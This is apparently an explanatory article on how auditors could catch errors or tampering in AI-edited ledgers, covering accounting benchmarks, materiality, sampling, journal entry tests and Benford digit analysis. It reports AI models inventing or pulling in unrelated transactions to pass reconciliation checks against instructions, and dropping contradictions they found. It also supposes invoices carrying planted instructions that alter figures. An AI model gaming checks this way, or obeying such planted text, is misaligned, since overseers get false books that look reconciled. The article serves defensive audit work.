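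The models had passed reconciliation checks along the way. A discussion on frontpage, a mirror of the forum Hacker News, quotes Penrose's explanation that models could satisfy a check by inventing transactions or "pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". The instructions had explicitly forbidden this. Penrose attributed it to the models' drive to make progress with the task, so it isn't evidence of a hidden aim. But the resulting records were still false, even though they looked reconciled.

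People also insert amounts to make two figures agree. Accountants call such an amount a plug, and one commenter in the discussion says the practice is common among bookkeepers. That is only an anecdote, but it explains why a careful reviewer wants to see the transactions behind a reconciliation.

Suppose the company's AI finds the $5,400 difference that Change A left in the purchases ledger. It could open the invoice and restore the right amount, or it could record a $5,400 discount that the supplier never gave. Either would bring the difference to zero, so a reviewer who sees only that result can't tell which the AI did. The reviewer would have to look at the correcting entry and ask for the supplier's confirmation of any discount. Agreement between the figures is even weaker evidence when an AI prepares both sides of the reconciliation.

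*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in a controlled experiment. Its benchmark has 710 bundles of made-up business documents, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements. From each bundle, a model has to write journal entries, cite the supporting documents and produce a balance sheet. In 230 of the bundles the documents contradict each other, and the model should report the contradiction and leave the books unfinished.

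The best of the six models, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Four of the others often produced balance sheets that didn't match their own entries. Only 7% of DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right, but 47% were right when an ordinary program calculated them from the model's entries. A simple check of each balance sheet against its entries would catch many of these errors.

Tumpati and colleagues tried such a check on three of these models. A program compared each model's balance sheet with its entries, gave the model the difference, and let it revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. However, the rate at which the models reported contradictions between documents fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

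This part of the experiment had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the 13 points amount to three bundles and could be chance, while the 52 points amount to 12. The fall probably happened because the program's message pointed the model to a mismatch in its own figures. The model then tried to remove the mismatch instead of considering whether the documents were at fault, which made it less likely to report the contradictions in them.

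A reviewer can't always rely on the citations either. Even when Gemini 3 Flash wrote an entry with the right accounts and amount, it cited the wrong documents 52% of the time, and firmer instructions about citations barely helped. Someone checking the steel entry might follow the AI's reference and open the wrong invoice.

Across all six models, 98% of the cases in which a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its transactions were correctly identified, but only 60% of those in which the amounts on an invoice didn't add up to its stated total. The documents were synthetic and had clean text, so these rates may be lower with real scans and missing pages.

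### Later accounting benchmarks

AccountingBench covered one company and models from mid-2025, and models have improved since. The same article in Public Accountant reports a test by Digits, a company that sells AI accounting software, in which no general-purpose model put more than 70% of transactions in the right category. Digits later reported 87% accuracy for the best general-purpose setup and 97.8% for its own product, though the two tests may not be comparable. Even at 87%, about 1,300 of the company's 10,000 entries would be in the wrong account, and the trial balance would reveal none of them.

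Models have more room to improve on harder tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks written by experienced accountants, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% on at least one.

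Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a failure in which a model identifies a discrepancy early in its work, then leaves it out of the final journal entry or contradicts it. A reviewer who saw only the finished entry wouldn't know that the model had found the problem.

Companies that sell accounting software report higher scores on their own tests. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, the best model still failed about one task in six.

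An opinion article in Accounting Today objects that benchmarks of this kind test a single attempt, whereas at firms a second AI flags inconsistencies, a person reviews the draft, and the client answers questions before the work is final. The criticism is fair, and error rates in practice are probably lower than the scores suggest. It applies less to AccountingBench, where the models faced monthly checks and passed some of them with false entries. An extra reviewer would have caught those entries only by looking at the transactions behind the matching totals.

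## Materiality and sampling: how small an error an audit looks for

Many companies have an outside auditor check their totals once a year. The auditor examines only some of the underlying transactions and looks for errors large enough to matter. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the local edition of the international standard on fraud, sets the goal of "reasonable assurance", which it describes as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". Even a well-planned audit can miss a large error. This risk is higher for fraud than for honest mistakes, since people who commit fraud usually try to hide it.

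### How auditors decide what matters

An error is material if its size or nature could change a reader's decision. Auditors use this idea to set three amounts. Overall materiality is the size at which errors, alone or together, could reasonably influence people who rely on the financial statements. Auditors plan their tests using a lower amount, performance materiality, which leaves a margin for errors the tests miss, so that several small errors are unlikely to add up to a material one. Errors below the third and lowest amount are clearly trivial, and the auditor doesn't need to list them.

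These terms come from the international standards ISA 320 and ISA 450. The US standards AS 2105 and AS 2810 are similar but use "tolerable misstatement" for the amount that guides the testing of an account. US auditors also take their test of materiality from case law, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information.

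Auditors commonly start by setting overall materiality at 5% of profit before tax. *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, describes this as in line with ISA 320. It also cites a 2017 review by the UK regulator, in which most firms set performance materiality at 50% to 75% of overall materiality. Suppose the company that bought the steel makes $3 million before tax. Its overall materiality is then $150,000, and its performance materiality is between $75,000 and $112,500. Firms often treat errors below about 5% of overall materiality as trivial. Here that threshold is $7,500, so the $5,400 error from Change B would count as trivial.

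Using these percentages still takes a lot of judgement. For the ICAEW article, an audit specialist asked three AI models to set materiality for a made-up luxury retailer. Claude Sonnet 4 used 5% of profit before tax, Copilot used 0.75% of revenue, and the three models' amounts varied a lot.

### Why a small error can still be material

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considers a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%. The managers and the auditor had decided that the errors were immaterial because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step in judging materiality but wrote that relying on one exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They listed circumstances that can make a small error material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit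 or increases managers' pay.

The list also includes errors that affect whether a company complies with its loan agreements. The $5,400 error is only 0.18% of the company's profit, but if it hides a breach of the debt limit, an auditor who finds it can't dismiss it as trivial.

The staff also warned against assuming that small intentional errors are immaterial. Intent alone doesn't make an error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality, because a manager who alters earnings presumably expects investors to care about the difference. The bulletin deals with managers, but the same reasoning would fit an outsider who plants an instruction to change a particular figure. It wouldn't fit an AI that miscopies a figure by accident.

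Companies that report to the SEC must also keep records that are accurate in "reasonable detail", even when the amounts are immaterial. In the SEC staff's view, insignificant errors that arise when a system is running normally generally don't break this rule, and an occasional miscopied entry is probably such an error. But leaving a known error in the books is unlikely to be reasonable if the company can fix it cheaply.

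All of this applies only after someone has found the error. Auditors plan most tests around the size of errors, and ISA 320 treats it as impracticable to design tests for every error that would matter only because of its nature. An auditor can set a lower materiality for a sensitive item, and would have good reason to if the company were close to its debt limit.

### Monetary unit sampling

Auditors often use monetary unit sampling to choose which entries to check. The method treats the purchases ledger as 10 million single dollars instead of 10,000 entries. The auditor selects dollars at regular intervals through the ledger and checks the entry each one belongs to, so a $50,000 entry is ten times as likely to be checked as a $5,000 entry.

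The interval depends on how much error the auditor can tolerate in the ledger and how confident they want to be. Suppose the tolerable error is $500,000, or 5% of purchases. For 95% confidence, auditors who expect to find no errors use a factor of 3.0:

- Interval: $500,000 ÷ 3.0 ≈ $166,667
- Sample size: $10,000,000 ÷ $166,667 ≈ 60

The factor comes from the chance of missing every error. If 5% of the dollars are false, 60 random draws will hit three false dollars on average. The chance that they hit none is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If the share of false dollars shrinks and the number of draws grows to keep the average at three, that chance approaches *e*⁻³, or about 5.0%.

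To draw the sample, the auditor picks a random starting point below $166,667, say $70,000, and adds up the entries from the top of the ledger. The entry that takes the running total past $70,000 goes into the sample, then the entry that takes it past $236,667, and so on. After Change A or Change B, the steel entry covers $42,800 of the running total, so its chance of selection is 42,800 ÷ 166,667, or about 26%. An average entry of about $1,000 has a 0.6% chance.

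Now suppose the AI has altered 100 entries scattered through the ledger, each recorded at $5,000, for a total of $500,000. Each entry has only a 3% chance of selection, but the auditor would draw three of them on average and has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a widespread change than a single one. It would probably reveal that an AI had misread a whole column of amounts, but it would probably miss one ordinary invoice changed by a planted instruction.

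An error in the sample also adds more than its own amount to the estimated total error. The steel entry is wrong by 12.6% of its recorded amount, and the auditor would apply that percentage to the whole interval, which gives an estimated error of about $21,000. The auditor would also ask how the error happened. If an AI had introduced it while rewriting the ledger, that would be a good reason to check more entries.

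These chances assume that the starting point is random and that the auditor compares each selected entry with the genuine invoice and notices any difference. If the AI has changed the auditor's copy of the invoice to match the ledger, an auditor who selects the false entry will see no difference.

A tolerable error of $500,000 is too high for a company with a profit of $3 million, though it keeps the arithmetic simple. If the auditor uses the performance materiality of $112,500 instead, the interval falls to $37,500 and the sample grows to about 267 entries. The auditor is certain to select the steel entry, because it is larger than the interval, but an average entry still has only a 2.7% chance of being selected. Auditors may take smaller samples when they have other evidence, such as successful tests of the company's controls.

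### Amounts that are too low

Selecting entries by their recorded amount works less well when that amount is too low. At its true $48,200, the steel entry would have had a 29% chance of being selected. If the AI had misplaced the decimal point and written $4,820, the chance would be 3%, although the error would be eight times as large. If the AI had deleted the entry, the auditor could never select it.

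The conclusion an auditor can draw from a clean sample has the same weakness. An entry of $5,000 can be overstated by at most $5,000, as when the company bought nothing, but it can be understated by any amount. Finding no errors in 60 entries therefore lets the auditor say with 95% confidence that the ledger isn't overstated by more than $500,000, but it doesn't set a similar limit on understatement. This matters for purchases because understating them inflates profit.

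Auditors get around this by selecting items from suppliers' statements, delivery records or payments made after the year end, and looking for each one in the purchases ledger. An auditor who selected the steel invoice from the supplier's statement would notice even a deleted entry.

### Journal entry testing

Auditors also search for suspicious journal entries, which record transactions or corrections in the general ledger. ISA 240 requires them to test some of these entries in every audit, however honest the managers seem. They must ask the people who prepare the accounts about unusual entries and get evidence that the list of entries is complete. They must also test some entries from the end of the period and decide whether to test others from earlier in it. Manual adjustments made after the books are closed, with little or no explanation, are among the riskiest.

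ICAEW's *Journals testing* advises auditors to use what they know about the company to choose risky journal entries, since picking entries at random has little benefit. Software can check every entry against rules and flag, for example, those made at a weekend or by an unusual user. Some programs also test the digits of the amounts against Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit should occur.

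The steel entry would probably pass because it has a real supplier, the usual account and an unremarkable amount. It also isn't listed separately in the general ledger, so the auditor would have to run the rules on the purchases ledger as well. A rule that flags entries changed after they were first recorded would find it, if the software logs changes. But if the AI had tidied supplier names throughout the ledger, the same rule might flag thousands of other entries.

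Even when suspicious entries stand out, rules tend to flag too many entries. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) compared rules with language models on 5,000 artificial postings, of which 50 were anomalous. It also tested Isolation Forest, an older statistical method that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the items that separate from the rest after only a few splits. The table gives the results for the rules, Isolation Forest and four of the six language models.

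| Method | Anomalies found (of 50) | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

The rules found every anomaly, but 19 out of 20 of their flags were false. Mistral 8B missed two anomalies but raised only 12 false alarms. At these rates, an auditor checking the company's 10,000 entries would have to investigate about 1,900 false alarms from the rules and about 24 from Mistral 8B. A larger model wasn't always better, as Mistral Small 22B raised 711 false alarms.

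Kadir and colleagues also tested the models on a real company's ledger, but nobody knew which entries were wrong. They treated the rules' verdicts as the correct answers, so this test measures how well a model agrees with the rules, not how well it finds fraud. It does show how much the models depended on the older method. Gemma 7B raised 32 false alarms with Isolation Forest's verdict in the prompt and 1,973 without it.

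Neither test included a case like the steel invoice, in which a genuine, ordinary entry has the wrong amount. Such an entry may look normal to a model without access to the invoice. Kadir and colleagues also point out that prompt injection in a ledger's free-text fields could manipulate a language model used for this work.

### New rules on fraud and guidance on AI

The revised ISA 240 applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), a web page from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards. *ISA (UK) 240*, from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives the same date for the British version. For companies that report by calendar year, the first audit under the new standard will cover 2027.

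Under the revised standard, auditors must make some of their tests unpredictable. IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a summary of the changes, describes a new "stand-back" requirement that auditors reconsider, before finishing, whether they judged the risks of fraud correctly and have enough evidence about them. If they find a false figure caused by fraud, they must weigh its nature as well as its size, and the standard lists its effect on loan agreements as one example of what to consider.

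Auditors must also investigate if something leads them to believe that a document isn't authentic, or that someone has changed its terms without telling them. This duty could apply to Change C only if something made the auditor suspicious. An auditor can ask the lender to confirm the terms without being suspicious.

The standard defines fraud as an intentional act by managers, directors, employees or third parties who use deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. A supplier who hides an instruction in an invoice would fit this definition. An accidental copying mistake by an AI would count as an error, but it is unclear whether a change that a model made for an aim of its own would count as fraud or error. The standard's guidance also warns that automation may reduce accidental errors without stopping managers from changing the amounts a system posts. Such changes may leave little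 or no visible trace.

In late March 2026 the UK regulator published guidance for audit firms that use AI in their own work. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance, FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), warns that a model's output can be wrong and that auditors can misread correct output. In one example, a tool summarises only the parts of contracts that concern leases, and the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts. An auditor who read such a summary of the loan agreement might never see the debt limit.

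The American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid in October 2026 that also covers companies' use of AI. It advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). An auditor who knew that an AI had rewritten the purchases ledger could choose a larger sample from the start.

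### Testing every entry

A program that compared all 10,000 ledger entries with their genuine invoices would find Change A and Change B every time, assuming it read the invoices correctly. With a sample of 60, the auditor has a 26% chance. Checking every entry therefore solves the problem of selection. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use language models, optimistically describes models as enabling "full population testing" in continuous audits.

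The difficulty is getting a true record to compare with. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, considered this in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). Audit firms had asked whether they would need to do more if a program matched every quantity invoiced to a quantity shipped and found no exceptions. The board declined to give a general answer, but said that when both sets of figures come from the company, the auditor may still need to examine a sample of records from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and payments, even after testing every entry.

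According to the PCAOB's website, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they already cover 2026 accounts. When auditors identify items that need a closer look, they must determine whether those items indicate errors or weak controls. If they test only certain items, they must also consider whether the rest could contain a material error. The amendments cover data analysis in general, not AI specifically.

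The most relevant change for an AI-edited ledger concerns outside records that reach the auditor through the company. For example, a customer may email a purchase order to the company, which stores it in a folder where its staff, or its AI, can edit files. Under the new paragraph .10A, the auditor must find out where such a record came from and how the company has handled it, then test either whether the company has modified the record or whether the controls that protect it work.

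Some audit firms doubted that they could comply, and the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry group, passed on their concerns to the board in a letter (CAQ, 2025). Two months later, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxed how the board enforces the rule. Auditors may skip the separate test if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. That conclusion will often be fair for a locked archive, but it is much harder to justify for a folder in which an AI has permission to edit every file.

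## Digit analysis: looking for tampering in the pattern of digits

Digit analysis tests statistically whether the digits in a set of figures occur as often as expected. An auditor can do this with the ledger alone, without invoices or bank statements to compare it with. The test covers every entry at once, and auditors use it mainly to choose entries for journal entry testing.

### Benford's law

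In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of books of logarithms, which people used for numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford found the same pattern in 1938 in data as different as river areas and death rates. In many sets of real figures, the share that begins with the digit *d* is close to

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

If the company's purchases ledger followed this law exactly, its 10,000 entries would divide as follows.

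| First digit | Expected share | Entries out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 3,010 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 1,761 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1,249 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 969 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 792 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 669 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 512 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 458 |

Steady growth produces this pattern. If a company's sales grow by 10% a year, they take just over seven years to go from $1 million to $2 million, but just over one year to go from $9 million to $10 million. On the way from $1 million to $10 million, the sales figure begins with 1 about 30% of the time.

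More generally, the law holds for figures that are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance. On that scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 makes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 9 to 10 only 4.6%. Data that cover several orders of magnitude (powers of ten) often come close to this even spread, especially when each figure is the product of other figures, such as an invoice amount calculated by multiplying a price by a quantity. Converting a ledger from dollars to euros changes many of the first digits, but the share of each digit stays about the same.

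The test suits a purchases ledger with amounts from a few dollars to tens of thousands. It is unsuitable for invoice numbers, because someone assigns them in sequence, and for figures in a narrow range, such as monthly rents between $2,000 and $2,900, which all begin with 2. Prices set just below a threshold, such as $9.99, are also unsuitable because they produce too many nines.

Dishonest figures can cluster below a threshold too. Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, imagines a manager who needs receipts only for expenses over £20, and so claims many of £18 and £19. These claims contain too many ones, eights and nines. A forensic accountant would want to find this cluster, but a shop's honest prices could produce a similar one.

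### First-two-digit and last-digit tests

The formula also works for the first two digits together, with *d* running from 10 to 99. About 4.1% of figures should begin with 10 and 0.44% with 99. With 90 groups instead of nine, an auditor can find clusters that don't show up in the first digit alone.

Suppose the company requires a second signature on invoices of $5,000 or more, and 50 of its ledger entries are fake invoices for amounts between $4,900 and $4,999. About 88 entries should begin with 49, but about 137 do. The excess is more than five times the standard error, which is the typical size of random variation. The same fakes raise the number of entries beginning with 4 by only about 1.5 standard errors, too little to stand out. (An auditor who examines 90 groups should expect four or five of them to pass the usual 5% test by chance, but rarely by such a wide margin.)

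Later digits in a number are more evenly distributed, and by the fourth, each of the ten digits occurs very nearly 10% of the time. A last-digit test therefore looks for final digits that occur much more or less than 10% of the time, which can happen when people make up amounts and favour certain endings. Round sums and prices ending in 99 cents also skew the results. *A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026) extends the idea to pairs of final digits, as an alternative to first-digit tests, which need data with a wide spread.

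### Chi-square and mean absolute deviation

The auditor also needs a measure of how far a whole set of figures departs from the law. The chi-square test takes each digit's observed count *O* and expected count *E* and adds up the results of

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

With nine possible first digits, this sum exceeds 15.51 by chance alone in 5% of cases and 20.09 in 1%, according to the critical values in *Benford's law first significant digit and distribution distances* (2017), a study of financial reports in developing countries.

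No real ledger follows Benford's law perfectly, and with enough entries even a trivial departure exceeds the chi-square threshold. *Benford's Law* (2013), which examines the digits in textbook exercises, calls this an "excess power" problem. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) applied chi-square to the first digits and the first two digits of six real data sets, including one of Oklahoma state expenses, and 11 of the 12 tests rejected the law.

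The accounting researcher Mark Nigrini proposed the mean absolute deviation (MAD) as a way around the problem. It takes the difference between the observed and expected share of each digit, ignores whether the difference is positive or negative, and averages the nine results. Nigrini's cut-offs for the first digit are:

- below 0.006: close conformity
- 0.006 to 0.012: acceptable conformity
- 0.012 to 0.015: marginally acceptable conformity
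- above 0.015: nonconformity

The two measures can differ widely on the same data. For 980,190 Oklahoma expenses, *How Much Is Too Much?* (Cano-Rodríguez, 2025) reports a chi-square of 978, more than 60 times the 5% threshold, but the MAD is 0.0025, well within the range for close conformity.

Another weakness of the cut-offs is that they stay the same whatever the number of figures. In simulations by Cano-Rodríguez, sets of 100 figures had an average MAD of 0.0235 even when 99% of the figures came from Benford's distribution, so a typical untampered set of that size would fail. In sets of 10,000, the average reached 0.0150 only after the simulation replaced a quarter of the figures with ones whose first digits were all equally common. A ledger of that size could therefore contain more than 2,000 such figures and still count as acceptable or marginally acceptable.

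The choice of measure can also affect how clear the result is. In *Note on pre-taxation reported data by UK FTSE-listed companies* (2025), chi-square tests of the companies' pre-tax incomes led to more ambiguous conclusions than the MAD did.

### How many entries have to change

The standard error of the share beginning with 1 shows how much that share varies by chance. For 10,000 entries it is

√(0.301 × 0.699 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046, or 0.46 percentage points

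If an AI changed the first digit of 50 entries from 1 to another digit, the share of entries beginning with 1 would fall by 0.5 percentage points, or about 1.1 standard errors. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The usual 5% test requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, or about 90 changed entries. For entries beginning with 9, whose share is smaller and varies less, about 41 would be enough. These numbers assume that the ledger matched the law exactly before the change. A real ledger will already deviate somewhat, so it could take more or fewer changes to reach the threshold.

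False entries are harder to find when their first digits are spread out. Cano-Rodríguez calculates what share of figures someone would have to replace with false ones, whose first digits are equally common, before the expected chi-square reached the 5% significance threshold.

| Figures in the data set | Share replaced | Number replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 13.2% | 132 |
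| 10,000 | 4.28% | 428 |
| 100,000 | 1.36% | 1,360 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.43% | 4,300 |

Even with 428 false entries in a ledger of 10,000, the test has slightly less than an even chance of raising a flag. The test needs that many because some of the false figures also begin with 1. About 129 of the original figures would have begun with 1, but so would about 48 of their replacements, so the count falls by only about 81. In a larger ledger, the test is sensitive to a smaller share of false entries, but it can also miss a greater number of them.

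Change A alters one entry from $48,200 to $42,800, so its first digit stays the same. In the first-two-digit test, the group beginning with 48 loses one of its roughly 90 entries and the group beginning with 42 gains one, but each group's count typically varies by nine or ten by chance. Both amounts end in zero, so a last-digit test shows no difference.

Change B has the same effect on the entries. The altered ledger total begins with 9 instead of 1, but an auditor would normally leave totals out of the test, and one more leading 9 among 10,000 figures would make no difference anyway.

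Digit analysis has very little to test in Change C. A loan agreement might contain 100 figures, but many would be dates, clause numbers and negotiated round sums, which we wouldn't expect to follow Benford's law. Even if all 100 did, 39 would have to be false before the test was likely to detect the tampering. The new limit of 3.5 also has the same first digit as the old one.

The size of an error doesn't determine whether digit analysis detects it, either. A misplaced decimal point in the steel entry would be a much larger error than Change A, but it would leave the leading digits unchanged.

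### Greek deficits and company accounts

Countries that wanted to join the euro had to meet limits on deficits and debt, which gave their governments a reason to make the figures look better. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) applied a Benford test to the relevant figures that EU states had reported to Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. The data covered about ten years and 27 countries, according to *Could Data Science Have Saved Greece* (Elliott, 2015). Among the euro states, Greece's figures departed furthest from Benford's law. Harford reports that they were particularly odd in 2000, just before Greece joined.

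In 2004 it emerged that the deficit figures behind Greece's entry to the euro were incorrect, and in late 2009 a new government raised the figure for that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to about 12.5%. But Rauch and colleagues published their results in 2011, after both errors were public. Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had abnormal digits, so an official with only the test results would have had four countries to investigate and wouldn't have known which of each country's figures were false.

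Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial statement errors*, applied the law to companies' published accounts. For each company and year, they calculated the MAD of the first digits in the financial statements, which they called the Financial Statement Divergence score. Their data came from Compustat, a large database of US company accounts, for 2001 to 2011. Columbia Business School's *Financial Fraud Detection Now as Simple as 1, 2, 3* (2014), a press release from the university where two of the three worked, reports that companies' scores fell after they corrected misstated accounts. This is probably the best evidence for the score, because it compares two versions of the same company's accounts. The press release also reports that the score predicted which companies would materially misstate their accounts.

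Amiram and colleagues found no significant departure from Benford's law in 86% of the sets of accounts and concluded that most conformed to it. Cano-Rodríguez objects that the average set had only 125 figures. With so few, the test would usually pass a set even if someone had replaced a third of its figures. The average divergence was about what one would expect if someone had replaced 35% of the figures.

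Honest accounts probably don't follow Benford's law very closely, since it would be surprising if a third of the figures in ordinary company accounts were false. *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy* (Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, 2025) makes this argument and shows that a manipulation of any size can raise the divergence score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, raising a profit from $9.9 million to $10.1 million changes the first digit from 9 to 1. If the accounts already had too many first digits of 9 and too few of 1, the false profit would lower the score and make them look more honest.

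Researchers still disagree about whether the score is useful for prediction. *Compared to What?* found that the Benford score did worse than both the F-score, a standard model for predicting misstatements, and a simple check for unusual sales growth. Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, got a more favourable result from a new Benford measure. Combined with the F-score, it predicted misreporting more accurately than the other models they tried, and on its own it made prediction possible in many more cases. The digits may well help an investor or regulator decide which companies to examine first, but these studies rank whole sets of accounts and don't identify which figure is false.

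### What a flag is worth

Many departures from the law have innocent causes. In *Benford's Law suggests lots of financial fraud*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Phil (2011) discusses an analysis of the accounts of more than 20,000 companies and points out that even a huge set of financial data can deviate from the law without widespread fraud or error. For example, the company that bought the steel might pay $45 a month for a phone line at each of 20 sites. That would add 240 entries a year beginning with 45, while the law predicts about 95 in the whole ledger. These legitimate payments would stand out far more than the 50 fake invoices just under $5,000.

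Even if honest ledgers deviated from Benford's law only by chance, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about five in every 100. Passing the test doesn't prove honesty either. Harford notes that the monthly returns reported by the fraudster Bernard Madoff were compatible with the law.

A flag is therefore a reason to check the entries behind it. If too many begin with 49, the auditor can list them, see who approved them and ask the suppliers to confirm them. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) similarly treat an anomaly in customs data as a sign of where officials need more controls, not as proof of fraud.

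A spreadsheet can count the first two digits of 10,000 entries in seconds, and the auditor can start without looking at any invoices. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Using Benford's Law to Assess Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) recommends digit analysis for payroll, travel expenses and other accounts with thousands or millions of entries. The sample of 60 entries described earlier would have about a three in four chance of including at least one of the 50 fake invoices, but the auditor would then have only one or two doubtful invoices and might not realise that there were dozens more. The digit test covers all 50 and shows that they cluster just below the limit for a second signature.

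### Figures produced by language models

Digit analysis depends on invented figures looking different from real ones. People who make up amounts tend to repeat themselves, and so do language models, though the models' patterns vary with the task.

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number 75,600 times in total, in seven languages and over three ranges. The models often repeated the same answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that models avoid round numbers when choosing a number, but only after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

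In financial advice, by contrast, models tend to favor multiples of 5. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages that models recommended for different investments. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of them were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected if all whole percentages were equally likely. With web search, the share fell to between 63% and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models.

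If a model had the same habit when inventing purchases, a last-digit test could reveal it. Suppose the last digits of the genuine amounts are evenly spread and 90% of the invented amounts are multiples of 5. About 110 invented entries among 10,000 would be enough for a statistically significant result at the 5% level. Genuine amounts include many round sums, however, so it would take more invented entries to reach that level in a real ledger. Nobody has shown that models invent invoices in the same way as investment advice.

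The first digits of invented figures may be less revealing, because models learn from text that follows Benford's law. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, confirmed that a 22-terabyte collection of training text follows the law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, especially 1s. In the wrong answers from one model, Mistral-7B, the first wrong digits closely followed Benford's law, wherever in the number they occurred.

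In genuine figures, only the leading digits are so uneven. If a model made errors of this kind in thousands of ledger entries, the later digits would contain too many ones and twos, which a test of those digits could detect. Change A fits the pattern, since it has a 2 where an 8 belongs, but a single case is not evidence of this bias. The models in the experiment were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they were calculating rather than copying. Shao and colleagues leave open whether larger models have the same bias.

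There is more to test in a whole data set than in a single number. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data* (2026) describes invented website traffic figures that seemed to have the right mixture of many small values and a few large ones, but statistical tests showed too much clustering and too few extreme values. In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst found that the second and third digits in a fake clinical trial were unevenly distributed. Benford's law doesn't apply to this kind of data.

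Fabricated data is harder to detect when it has been refined to look authentic. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 12 sets of patient data and ran 304 statistical tests on them. The tests found 103 signs of fabrication, including repetitive last digits in seven cases. In a second group of 12, which the researchers had refined to look more authentic, the same number of tests found only 14 signs, and four of the sets passed as genuine. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of fabricated tables in scientific papers, notes that older checks on digits and arithmetic are powerful when their assumptions hold, but weren't designed for wholly AI-written papers.

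All these studies concern figures that a model made up or calculated. If an AI edits the company's ledger and alters only the steel invoice, the other 9,999 amounts are still genuine and their digits follow the same pattern as before. Even a very strong bias toward certain digits would affect only one entry.

Digit analysis is most likely to work on a completely invented ledger, but auditors have more direct ways to expose one. *From dummy data to deepfakes* (Gould, 2025) shows how accountants can use AI to produce realistic ledgers and invoices in seconds for training, and warns that fraudsters can do the same. It advises auditors to check records against data obtained directly from third parties, such as bank feeds and confirmations from suppliers. These checks can expose an invented purchase even if its digits look ordinary, because the bank will have no record of the payment.

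## Four-eyes review: checking by a second person

Many companies and law firms have a four-eyes rule, under which a second person must check and approve work before it takes effect. By comparing an altered invoice with the ledger, a reviewer can find the one change among 10,000 invoices that digit analysis would miss. The rule can cover contracts as well as ledgers, because a reviewer can check a figure without having a total to compare it with. How well the rule works depends on what the second person checks and how closely.

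### What counts as a second check

Separation of duties is a related control that splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone. One clerk might enter the steel invoice, another release the payment and a third reconcile the bank account. A dishonest clerk would then need an accomplice. But none of the three has to repeat another's work, so the clerk who releases the payment may send whatever amount is in the ledger.

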